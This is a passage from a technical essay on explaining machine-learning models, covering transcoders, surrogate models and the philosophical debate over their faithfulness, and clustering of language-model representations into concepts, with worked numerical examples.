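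It is harder to tell how often this happens in real language models, because nobody knows their true steps. When the critics trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Separate transcoders trained the same way had roughly equal numbers across layers. We would expect this difference if the critics are right, but a first layer could also have many active features for good reasons, such as replacing long chains of amplification. One reply to the critics is that skipped steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions about new inputs. That may be enough for predicting the model's outputs, but it isn't enough for finding out whether the model works out an intermediate result, as in the Dallas example.

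### Features that match single neurons

A second criticism is that transcoders often reproduce the neurons they replace. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They compared each feature's input weights and decoder vector with the corresponding weights of every neuron in the layer. They called a feature a neuron feature if both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

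In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such features made up 5.9% of the transcoder's features for the smallest model and 37.1% for the largest. But they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all activations, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as the other features. The features in an attribution graph for a late layer will therefore often be essentially the same as the model's neurons.

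Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neuron features tended to reappear when they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, whereas other features varied more. Neuron features also matched the original layer better in how they responded to small changes in the input. This suggests that the other features depend more on the training run and less on the model.

Ameisen and colleagues found neurons worse than transcoders on all their measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski got a similar result when they kept only the most active neurons and set the rest to zero. But after they trained a linear correction for the output of these neurons, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders. The transcoders still reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately, so part of what they reconstruct apparently has little effect on predictions.

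Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase and looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The transcoder feature was active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron almost never was. Neurons also tend to mix several concepts when they are weakly active. In early layers, few transcoder features match neurons. This last comparison checks each feature against the neurons of one layer, so it is less informative about cross-layer features, which write to many layers.

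The criticism matters in practice because transcoders take a lot of computation to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. They themselves expected graphs made from plain neurons to give useful insights.

### An open model in place of a closed one

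Outsiders can't train a transcoder for a closed model without its activations. They can instead study an open model that hasn't been trained to imitate the closed one and hope that the results carry over. The comparison by Chlenski and colleagues partly tests whether they do. For Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models answering questions from the BoolQ collection, it found a median r² of 0.72 for answers and 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences.

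The second figure varied widely between pairs of models, from 0.83 for two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters to as low as 0.03 for some other pairs. For comparison, the researchers got 0.175 when they shuffled the effects and at least 0.913 when they repeated the measurements. The typical pair therefore agrees well above chance, but disagrees too much for measurement noise to explain. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.168, while agreement on the answers stayed at 0.72. An open model is thus a worse guide to a closed one when the explanation is more detailed.

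### Why similar attention predicts so little

Chlenski and colleagues also measured how much attention each of the five open models they ran themselves paid to each sentence just before answering. The median r² between models' attention was 0.90, but it was 0.002 when they used one model's attention to predict the effects of deletions in another.

The geometry of the final layer helps to explain this. The log-odds of "yes" are a dot product z · v, where z is the model's final vector for the prompt and v is a fixed direction that separates "yes" from "no". If deleting a sentence changes z by Δz, then

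change in log-odds = Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(angle between Δz and v)

Suppose v has length 1 and a deletion shifts z by 5 units. The log-odds change by 2 if the cosine is 0.4, by −2 if it is −0.4, and not at all if it is 0. The same deletion can therefore shift z equally far in two models but move their answers in opposite directions. In the experiment, the median agreement between models was 0.84 for the size of the shift but only 0.20 for the cosine. Most cosines were close to zero, so even a large shift often had little effect on the answer.

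Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a sentence supports "yes" or "no". They also seem to depend more on the text than on the answer. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, agreed little with the others on answers, but its attention was on much the same parts of the text. Some of this similarity may come from the scoring method, because Chlenski and colleagues added up the attention to all the tokens in a sentence, so long sentences could easily get high scores in every model. An auditor therefore can't conclude from similar attention patterns that the same evidence drives two models' answers.

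### Holding the correct answer fixed

The gap between 0.72 and 0.45 partly reflects how r² works. Suppose one model has log-odds of 4, 4, 6 and 6 on four questions with the answer "yes", and another has 4, 6, 4 and 6. For these questions, r² is 0. If we add four questions with the answer "no" and the same numbers with minus signs, r² over all eight is 0.92, because both models give positive numbers for "yes" and negative ones for "no". They still don't agree on the differences among questions with the same answer. The effect of a deletion is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the offset between "yes" and "no" questions cancels out.

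Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both medians for questions that share a correct answer, and then for the questions that both models in a pair got right.

| Questions | Agreement on answers (r²) | Agreement on effects of deletions (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
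| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Holding the correct answer fixed removes most of the gap, but almost entirely because agreement on the answers falls. Agreement on the effects stays near 0.43, so the models still differ considerably in which sentences drive their answers. In the last two rows, selecting questions that both models got right removes all the log-odds on the wrong side of zero. A narrower range of values usually lowers r², so these rows don't show that the models agree more about evidence than about answers.

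An open model can also be a good surrogate on some prompts despite weaker average results. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o and ranked the prompts by how strongly a single sentence supported the answer. In the top third, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's in 82% of cases, compared with 29% expected by chance and 63% from counting shared words. The two models' most influential sentences matched in 47% of the other prompts. Ranking the prompts by Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help. An auditor could therefore rely on the open model mainly where one sentence clearly matters most.

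Such a result applies only to the kind of change the auditor tested. On a harder set of questions with three possible answers, Chlenski and colleagues rewrote the general instructions before each question and recorded how the log-odds shifted. The average r² between models for these shifts was only 0.09. Two models that respond similarly to a missing sentence may respond differently to new instructions, so the auditor would have to measure each kind of agreement separately.

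## Whether a simplified model can explain the original

Many surrogates disagree with the original model on some inputs, and even one that never disagrees may reach its outputs by a different route. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should therefore not rely on surrogates when they decide about matters such as parole, medical treatment or credit. Her case has three premises:

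- If a surrogate always agreed with the original model, nobody would need the original.
- If it doesn't always agree, it is wrong for some inputs.
- People shouldn't base high-stakes decisions on an explanation that may be wrong.

She concludes that they should use models simple enough to understand from the start, such as short rule lists.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise is true of a surrogate that is easy to read and matches the original on every input, because a lender could use the surrogate to score applicants instead. But the single tree that exactly matches a large ensemble can be too big to read, in which case the lender would gain nothing by switching to it. An auditor who finds a perfect surrogate for a lender's secret model cannot replace that model, but can still learn from the surrogate how the lender treats people.

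An explanation can also be exact without covering every input. For applicants with high income, the loan model reduces to 0.5 + 0.4 × postcode − 0.1 × debt. This formula matches the model exactly for them, but the lender still needs the full model for everyone else. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that narrowing a surrogate's coverage, the range of inputs it applies to, makes it easier to achieve both high fidelity and simplicity. Rudin's statement that explanations "must be wrong" is therefore too strong. For example, it is true that debt lowers every applicant's score by 0.1, even though this leaves out most of the loan model.

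The second premise is hard to dispute, but Rudin infers more from it. She argues that if a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, so people can trust neither the explanations nor the original. Her conclusion follows only if nobody can tell which explanations are wrong, but anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree about a particular applicant.

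This check is limited because a surrogate can give the right output for the wrong reason. If the lender approves scores of 0.5 or more, both the loan model and its linear surrogate refuse everyone with low income, but the surrogate wrongly implies that postcode affects these applicants' scores. A surrogate can therefore give wrong explanations more often than wrong outputs.

Whether the third premise is reasonable depends on the alternatives. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of these, most questionnaires will contain at least one error, and explaining the model doesn't prevent such errors. When her team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the team gained more by interpreting the results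 and correcting the data.

A court or lender has little reason to accept a black box when an interpretable model is just as accurate. For lending data, *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* reports the view of some leading scholars that black boxes are probably no more accurate than interpretable models. On a table of medical insurance costs, however, the neural network in *Faithful to What?* clearly beat a linear model, although a more flexible interpretable model might have closed the gap. Rudin grants that neural networks do much better in computer vision. Nobody has built a rule list that writes text as well as a language model, so people who want to use a language model must accept an imperfect explanation or none.

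Imperfect explanations sometimes improve decisions. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists used a model to help them look for lung lesions. When they also saw which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model, they were 4.7 percentage points more accurate and more likely to overrule it when it was wrong. The experiment used highlighted images rather than fitted surrogates, so it tests Rudin's third premise only in its general form. Other studies cited in the paper found that explanations made joint decisions worse or increased people's bias towards automated advice. The premise is therefore too sweeping, but a hospital would need to test its own explanations before relying on them.

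### A justification in place of the reason

Another objection applies even to surrogates that almost always match the original model. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history in data on reoffending. A surrogate could therefore use race to imitate COMPAS closely, even if COMPAS itself never used race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica was mistaken to infer that COMPAS depended on race from a linear model fitted to its scores. She would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

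Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses the name "rationalization objection" for the worry that the reasons a surrogate model gives for a prediction need not be the ones behind it. He quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the apparent benefit of such explanations "fool's gold" for this reason. As Fleisher states the objection, a surrogate computes a different function from the original and imitates it imperfectly, so it probably doesn't provide much understanding.

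Hatherley and colleagues give an example of how a justification can differ from a reason. A manager turns down a technical improvement and blames the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. The lack of money may be a good justification, but anyone who finds the money will still be turned down. A refused applicant who acts on a false reason is in the same position. Hatherley and colleagues add that people rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements either. That comparison may excuse a surrogate model for giving a false reason, but it doesn't help the applicant who acts on it.

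*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) claims that people can't use such explanations to contest a decision, because the explanations have no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced it. This is true only of some surrogates and some kinds of reason. An applicant may want to know which inputs made the difference, or which steps the model went through. The calculating program and the lookup program go through different steps, but changing an applicant's income has the same effect in both. A surrogate that uses a third method can also be right about that effect, if the analyst changed the income and recorded what the original did. ProPublica couldn't run this kind of test because it had only past records, in which race and criminal history varied together. The paper's claim does hold for questions about the steps, because a surrogate can match the original's outputs while going through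 different steps.

The same paper says that approximating a complex function with a simpler one unavoidably leads to instability, meaning that similar inputs can receive very different explanations. This can't be true in general, since a global linear surrogate gives every applicant the same coefficients.

### Surrogates as idealized models

Fleisher accepts that surrogates work differently from their originals and are sometimes wrong, but he denies that this prevents understanding. Scientific models have the same two faults. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T:

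PV = nRT

Here n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. The law treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another, which is false of every real gas. Students who learn it still understand gases better than before. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with those that haven't, and a model from game theory helps explain how this habit could evolve. That model departs further from the truth, because it assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. Philosophers call such deliberate misrepresentations idealizations.

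Fleisher lists three signs that a false assumption is an idealization rather than a mistake: it simplifies the model, it marks factors that hardly matter by giving them an obviously false value, such as zero, and it directs attention to the pattern that interests the user. He finds all three in LIME. Its linear formula is simple enough for people to work out by hand, it greys out the unimportant parts of an image, and it concentrates on small changes to the input, which are the ones an applicant can most easily make.

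The last two signs fit LIME less well than he suggests. Physicists know that molecules attract one another, so none of them takes the zero in the gas law literally. Readers of a LIME explanation have no such knowledge, and a zero there may only mean that the feature has a middling value. LIME also doesn't concentrate on small changes at its default kernel width for tabular data.

Fleisher treats the signs as fallible evidence and says that a surrogate must also predict well, as any scientific model must. He concedes that many current surrogates may fall short, since explanation methods often disagree and developers can make some of them give misleading results. He concludes only that no argument of principle rules surrogates out.

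*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) compares surrogate models to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Experts who know these limits can use the approximation safely, but a layperson who hears it presented as the explanation may apply it where it fails.

### A model of a model

The gas law describes the same gases as more accurate physical theories do, whereas a surrogate describes another model. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez examines what this difference means for very simple surrogates, such as short rule lists and small decision trees. He calls them toy surrogate models, after the extremely simple "toy models" that scientists use to begin understanding something complicated.

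Páez argues that surrogate models belong to neither of the two standard types of idealization. Scientists hope to remove Galilean idealizations as their computers and mathematics improve, but a surrogate without its simplifications would be the original black box. An Aristotelian idealization keeps only the true causes that make a difference. Many different surrogates can be equally accurate, so Páez doubts that any one of them has identified those causes. He concludes that there is no ground truth for judging how well a surrogate represents the original model.

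That seems too pessimistic when an analyst can query the original. A few queries to the loan model show that both its three-leaf and four-leaf trees are wrong about debt.

Páez would instead judge a toy surrogate as a tool, by whether it helps a particular person use the original model and predict what it would do in other cases. The surrogate has to imitate the original reasonably well, and researchers have to test whether its intended users understand it. Such tests are uncommon. He cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have altered a decision. Only 36 of the papers included a study with users.

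One of his own examples, a checklist for bail decisions based on age and previous failures to appear in court, supports Rudin more than it supports surrogates. On a dataset of 165,000 cases, the checklist performed as well as random forests that used 64 features. Its developers fitted it to the case records, not to a forest's predictions, so a court could use it in place of the forest.

Even an exact copy of an accurate model can give a wrong picture of the world. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that no gain in accuracy or faithfulness can fix this, because the model may predict well from correlations that aren't causes. They accept that the explanation can suggest hypotheses, which scientists must check against other evidence. In the loan model, postcode 1 raises the score of applicants with high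 income, but this doesn't show that moving there makes anyone more likely to repay. Páez suggests that patients could use a tree extracted from a model of diabetes risk to decide which habits to change, but concedes that such trees don't supply the causal knowledge this requires.

### Sullivan's test

In *SIDEs* (short for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations"), Sullivan (2024) agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is no objection, but wants researchers to show that a method's distortions are useful. Under her framework, researchers examine a method's limitations and distortions and judge whether they could be part of a successful idealization like those in the natural sciences. If they could not, they are deceptive, as the critics say.

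Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations are prone to fail this test. Her analysis is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often the methods mislead people. She proposes remedies, which puts her between Fleisher's defence and Rudin's advice to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions.

### A gas law and a credit model

Physicists know when the ideal gas law is accurate. They can compare it with the van der Waals equation, which corrects for the space that molecules take up (b) and their attraction to one another (a):

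P = nRT / (V − nb) − an² / V²

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in 25 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 0.994. In half a litre at the same temperature, they give 49.9 and 40.0 bar, so the ideal gas law's result is about 25% too high. An engineer can anticipate this error from the amount of gas and its volume, which are both quantities in the ideal gas law.

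Now suppose the loan model has a fourth input, bankruptcy, which lowers the score by 0.5. It is 1 for 2% of each of the eight kinds of applicant, which are equally common. The surrogate is the old formula, which omits bankruptcy. Its R² is 0.96, and with an approval threshold of 0.5, it makes the same decision as the model for 99.25% of applicants.

Of 10,000 applicants, 200 have gone bankrupt. The model refuses all of them, but the surrogate would approve 75. The surrogate refuses the other 125 too, so they count as successes in the agreement rate, but it still misleads them. For an applicant with low income, postcode 1 and no debt, the surrogate implies that a high income would raise the score from 0.1 to 0.9 and get the loan approved. In the model, the score would be only 0.4 because of the bankruptcy.

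This surrogate has all three of Fleisher's signs, since it is simpler than the model, sets a minor influence to zero and shows the pattern that matters to most applicants. A regulator who wants to know how the lender treats different postcodes could reasonably call it an idealization. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) allows for models whose errors fall among "cases we do not care about". But this surrogate's errors matter to the 200 applicants, who have a legal claim to the real reason. US law requires lenders to explain credit decisions. *Towards algorithm auditing* notes that they usually do so with a list of at most four reasons, and a list based on this surrogate would never mention bankruptcy.

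### What users need to know about the errors

Mittelstadt and colleagues say that users must know where an approximation is reliable, where it fails and where its accuracy is uncertain. They add that developers of surrogates generally avoid testing this. In the credit example, the surrogate fails for people who have gone bankrupt, but its formula doesn't include bankruptcy, so these applicants can't tell from it that they are exceptions.

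An overall fidelity score doesn't solve this problem. An auditor who compares the two models' decisions on 100 random applications has a 47% chance of finding no disagreement. Comparing the scores is better, because the sample has an 87% chance of including someone who has gone bankrupt, whose score the surrogate misses by 0.5. If the auditor already suspects the effect, they can find it at once by adding a bankruptcy to an existing application and running the model again. Effects that nobody suspects are harder to find, especially if they concern very few people.

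What counts as an error also depends on how people use the surrogate. Predicting decisions requires knowing how often the two models' outputs differ, while advising applicants requires knowing whether both models respond in the same way when an input changes. The 125 refused applicants show that agreement on outputs doesn't guarantee agreement on how the models respond to changes.

Physicists can also explain why the gas law fails, which helps them predict its errors under new conditions. Analysts usually know a surrogate's errors only from the inputs they tried. If a recession raised the share of bankrupt applicants from 2% to 20%, the surrogate's agreement with the model would fall to 92.5%, and the lender could not have foreseen this from the original test.

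In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose maintaining a surrogate the way scientists maintain a theory. They start from constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory must agree with everything people have observed but need not be true of what they can't observe. Their surrogate must match every recorded output of the black box. Whenever a new output contradicts it, the people responsible must revise it and document the change. They would have to revise it after the first bankrupt applicant whose score it got wrong, even if it was still accurate on average. But this rule doesn't guarantee that the surrogate will match the black box on unrecorded cases, and Müller and colleagues don't claim that it describes the black box's true reasoning. They also assume that the black box doesn't change.

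Once the lender knows about the effect of bankruptcy, it can state that the surrogate applies only to people who have never gone bankrupt. The surrogate is exact for them, and its limits are clearer than those of the gas law. But a real credit model might have hundreds of inputs that each matter for a few people, and a list of these exceptions could become as hard to read as the model. The lender would then have to either choose which applicants to leave without a correct explanation or, as Rudin advises, use a simpler model.

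## Clustering internal representations into concepts

Clustering groups a network's internal representations, whereas surrogate models imitate its outputs. An analyst then names what the members of each cluster share. The analyst also has to choose the layer, the distance measure and usually the number of clusters, and changing any of these can change which concepts appear.

For language models, each item in a cluster is usually a single word as it appears in a particular sentence. "Bank" gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans, so the two uses can end up in different clusters.

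### Four sentences on two axes

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first reflects a sentence's topic and the second its sentiment, and four sentences have these representations:

- "The soup was awful": (0, 0)
- "The soup was lovely": (0, 1)
- "The train was awful": (3, 0)
- "The train was lovely": (3, 1)

K-means, a widely used algorithm, divides vectors into K clusters and tries to make the total squared error as small as possible:

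squared error = Σ ‖x − centre of x's cluster‖²

The program starts with K cluster centres, for example K of the vectors picked at random. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Splitting the sentences into two clusters by topic puts the centres at (0, 0.5) and (3, 0.5). Every sentence is 0.5 from its centre, so the squared error is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Splitting by sentiment puts the centres at (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1), and the squared error is 4 × 2.25 = 9. The topic split has the lowest error of any split into two clusters. If the sentiment axis is stretched to five times its length, so that the sentence about the lovely soup is at (0, 5) and the one about the lovely train is at (3, 5), the sentiment split has the lowest error instead.

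| Split | Squared error, original axes | Squared error, sentiment axis stretched fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| By topic | 1 | 25 |
| By sentiment | 9 | 9 |

Stretching the axis adds no information to the layer. If an engineer multiplied the sentiment activation by five and divided the next layer's weights for it by five, the network would give the same outputs, but the analyst would find different concepts in the layer. Clusters therefore depend on the scale of the activations, which may not match how strongly each activation affects the output.

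K-means can also stop at a poor solution. If the program starts with the two soup sentences as centres, "The train was awful" joins the awful soup sentence and "The train was lovely" joins the lovely soup sentence. The centres move to (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1). No sentence then changes cluster, so the program stops with an error of 9. Two of the six possible pairs of starting sentences lead to this result. Analysts can guard against this by running the program several times and keeping the solution with the lowest error.

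Hierarchical clustering starts with each vector in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until one is left, so it needs no random start. Under Ward's rule, it always chooses the merger that increases the squared error least. Here, it joins the two soup sentences and then the two train sentences, and each merger adds 0.5 to the error. The last merger adds 9. An analyst can cut the resulting tree at any level, but the standard algorithm compares all pairs of vectors, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of vectors.

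The error alone can't determine the number of clusters, because the lowest possible error never rises as clusters are added. In this example, it is 10 with one cluster, 1 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four. Analysts often look for an elbow, the point after which further clusters bring little improvement. Here it is clearly at two, but the choice is rarely this easy with real networks.

### Image segments and words

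ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) is an early method for images. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) applied it to Inception-V3, an image classifier. ACE takes 50 photographs of one class, such as police vans, and cuts them into segments at three levels of detail. It enlarges each segment to the size of a normal image, runs it through the network, and groups the segments by applying k-means to their representations at a late layer. It then discards segments far from their cluster's centre.

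ACE measures a cluster's importance by shifting the representation of each photograph slightly towards the cluster and calculating how often this raises the score for the class. Tyres and the police logo were important for police vans, but asphalt was not. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

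Thirty people tested whether ACE's clusters were coherent by looking at six image segments at a time and picking the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for groups that other people had put together by hand. They agreed less about what to call the clusters. When they described a cluster in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

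In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) applied hierarchical clustering to BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018. They took about 210,000 words in context from news sentences, leaving out grammatical words such as "the" and words that were very rare or frequent in their sample. They divided BERT's representations of these words at each layer into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 (87%) to be meaningful.

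Many of these clusters were more specific than ordinary grammatical categories. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its closest neighbour in the tree contained those used for sums of money. Another put "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" together with "mothers" and "granny", even where the sentences didn't mention anyone's sex. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a standard part of speech, meaning that at least 90% of their words belonged to it. With nine broader categories, the share rose to about half.

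### From clusters to single predictions

A cluster describes part of a layer, but by itself it doesn't show which concepts a particular prediction involved. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) describes LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), which combines clusters with feature attribution. LACOAT first clusters the representations of words in the training data. For a new input, it ranks the words using integrated gradients and keeps the top ones that together account for half of the total attribution. A small classifier assigns each of these words to a cluster, and ChatGPT describes what the cluster has in common with the input.

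An ordinary attribution might show that the word "trump" mattered, while LACOAT also shows whether the model grouped it with verbs, family names or names of towers. At the last layer of a sentiment classifier, the most important token is usually a special one that represents the whole sentence, so the clusters group sentences instead of words. In one example, BERT wrongly classified a negative film review as positive, and the matching cluster contained both praise and complaints. When the researchers replaced "laughing" with "kidding", the prediction became correct and the review moved to a cluster that ChatGPT described as negative.

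Two models can also give the same correct answer from different clusters. Yu and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa and RoBERTa on the same data for the task. For one word, XLM-RoBERTa's cluster was large and had many finance terms, while RoBERTa's was small and contained mostly units of measurement. In a test with 50 inputs, annotators said the clusters helped them understand the predictions, but mostly judged that ChatGPT's descriptions neither helped nor hindered. The descriptions were least useful when the model was wrong, because ChatGPT then tended to report no relationship.

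Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, used the same approach for models trained on computer code. They divided about 310,000 tokens into 350 clusters with k-means, because hierarchical clustering was too computationally demanding. They also removed very frequent tokens, such as semicolons, which would otherwise have formed huge clusters. In the last layer of CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters had at least 90% of their tokens in one syntactic category. The sign "<" can compare two numbers, enclose a data type or begin a section of PHP, and one can often tell which from the cluster the token is in.

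Three researchers examined explanations of a model that identifies programming languages. They judged that the most influential token alone explained the prediction in 24% of cases. In another 37%, the token was insufficient but its cluster helped. Clusters therefore add useful information to token scores, at least on this simple task. Sharma and colleagues had more trouble with a model that detects compilation errors, whose attributions were unstable.

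### Codebooks and curved groups

Hierarchical clustering needs so much memory that it limits how much text researchers can use. Dalvi and colleagues put the requirement at about 400 GB for 200,000 vectors. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a method that learns clusters from small batches of data. An encoder transforms each representation, a quantizer replaces the result with the nearest vector in a codebook of about 400, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original representation from that vector. During training, each codebook vector moves gradually towards the average of the encoded representations assigned to it, much like the centres in k-means.

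On film reviews processed by Qwen2.5-3B, the codebook method needed 2.5 GB of memory for 500,000 tokens and k-means needed 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering used 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger samples. The codebook method took about nine minutes and k-means about seven. K-means can work in small batches, so the difference in memory between it and the codebook method probably depends partly on the software.

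All these methods favour compact groups. If the days of the week lay on a ring, k-means could cut the ring into arcs and hide the cycle. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of any shape, which they call concept manifolds. They reduced the representations at 100,000 token positions to 50 numbers each with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then used the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN to find dense regions with at least 50 tokens and marked everything else as noise.

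Across nine models or model versions, HDBSCAN placed a median of only 45% of tokens in clusters, treating the rest as noise. The share fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in late ones. K-means would have assigned every token to a cluster, so a concept list from k-means can look more complete than the layer's structure justifies. The share HDBSCAN clusters also depends on the minimum cluster size and on what UMAP preserves.

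Specht and colleagues used these clusters mainly to compare models, layers and languages. They measured how much cluster membership overlapped between the English and Mandarin versions of the same sentence. In Qwen3-4B, the average overlap was 0.245 for real pairs and 0.196 for shuffled ones, so most of it did not depend on the sentences having the same meaning. In GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, the overlap was 0.141 for real pairs and 0.140 for shuffled ones.

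### Clusters and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that resembles a transcoder, except that it reproduces the same vector it receives. It represents the vector as a sum of feature directions, only a few of which are active at once:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature. K-means approximates x by a single cluster centre. With two clusters split by topic, it represents "The train was lovely" as (3, 0.5) and loses the sentiment. A sparse autoencoder could represent the same sentence exactly as (3, 0) + (0, 1), with one feature for trains and another for praise.

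The difference grows with the number of properties. Ten independent yes-or-no properties can occur in 1,024 combinations. K-means would need 1,024 clusters to separate them all, while a sparse autoencoder could represent them with ten features. Clusters are better suited to a property that holds in one region of the layer but doesn't become stronger in any one direction. Clustering also assigns each token to a single group, which is easier to read than a list of active features.

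Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, compared both methods by removing concepts. For each sentence, they took the word with the highest attribution, found its cluster or strongest features, and removed the corresponding directions from the sentence's representation. They measured how much this reduced the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from the representation.

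Neither clustering nor sparse autoencoders did better in every model. In BERT, removing autoencoder features reduced the probe's accuracy on news topics by up to 64% of its original value, compared with 10.5% for clustering. In Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, removing autoencoder features reduced accuracy by less than 2% on all three datasets, while clustering reduced it by between 4.7% and 23.6%. The comparison is uneven because the researchers removed several directions for the autoencoder and only one for a cluster.

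*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* reports a similar comparison for a newer Qwen model. Removing a codebook concept changed the model's confidence in its prediction by 0.296 on film reviews, compared with 0.058 for an autoencoder concept. But the researchers assigned each token only to its strongest autoencoder feature, which discards the autoencoder's main advantage. The autoencoder was also general-purpose, while the codebook had been fitted to the film reviews. The result is therefore better evidence that the codebook can summarize one task than that it can generally replace sparse autoencoders.

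Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, raise a more basic objection to sparse autoencoders. Nobody has established how a language model's representations relate to human concepts, so there is no clear criterion for whether a feature captures one. The same objection applies to clusters. Liu and colleagues define a concept as a hidden variable behind the text, such as tense or topic. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a representation is approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of these variables' values. The theorem assumes that the context almost completely determines the concepts, which isn't true when a sentence is ambiguous.

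### Clusters of heatmaps and gradients

Analysts can also cluster explanations, such as heatmaps that score each pixel of an image by its effect on a prediction. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) clustered the heatmaps of many predictions to find the different strategies a classifier used to recognize one class. For photographs of horses, one cluster had high scores on a source tag in the corner of the image. The classifier had learned to use the tag because it appeared on many training photographs of horses. Adding the tag to a picture of a car made the classifier label it a horse. Someone checking one heatmap at a time could have missed this pattern or taken it for an isolated mistake.

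*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) clustered a language model's next-token predictions by the gradient of the loss on each one. Predictions with similar gradients probably depend on similar parts of the network. One cluster contained predictions that continue a numbered sequence, and another contained predictions of line breaks in fixed-width text. The surrounding words could be quite different within a cluster, so clustering the texts might not have grouped these predictions.

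For gradients, direction matters more than length. Suppose three predictions have the gradients (2, 1), (8, 4) and (1, −2). The ordinary distance from the first gradient to the third is 3.2, less than the 6.7 to the second. But the first two point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, while the first and third are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Clustering by cosine similarity therefore groups the first two predictions, whose gradients would change the parameters in the same proportions.

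### Whether the cluster exists

People often describe a cluster by saying that a model "has a concept of percentages". They are claiming that the cluster exists, that the model uses it, and that its name is right, and each claim needs a separate test.

K-means returns K clusters even if the vectors are spread evenly. To check whether a cluster reflects the layer's structure, an analyst can repeat the procedure with different random seeds, samples of inputs and numbers of clusters. The Rand index measures how well two clusterings agree. It is the share of all pairs of items that both clusterings put together or both keep apart. The topic and sentiment splits of the four sentences agree on two of six pairs, so their Rand index is 0.33.

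The Rand index is misleading when there are many clusters, because most pairs of items are then in different clusters in any clustering. Two unrelated clusterings with 100 equal clusters agree on about 98% of pairs. Analysts therefore often use the adjusted Rand index, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

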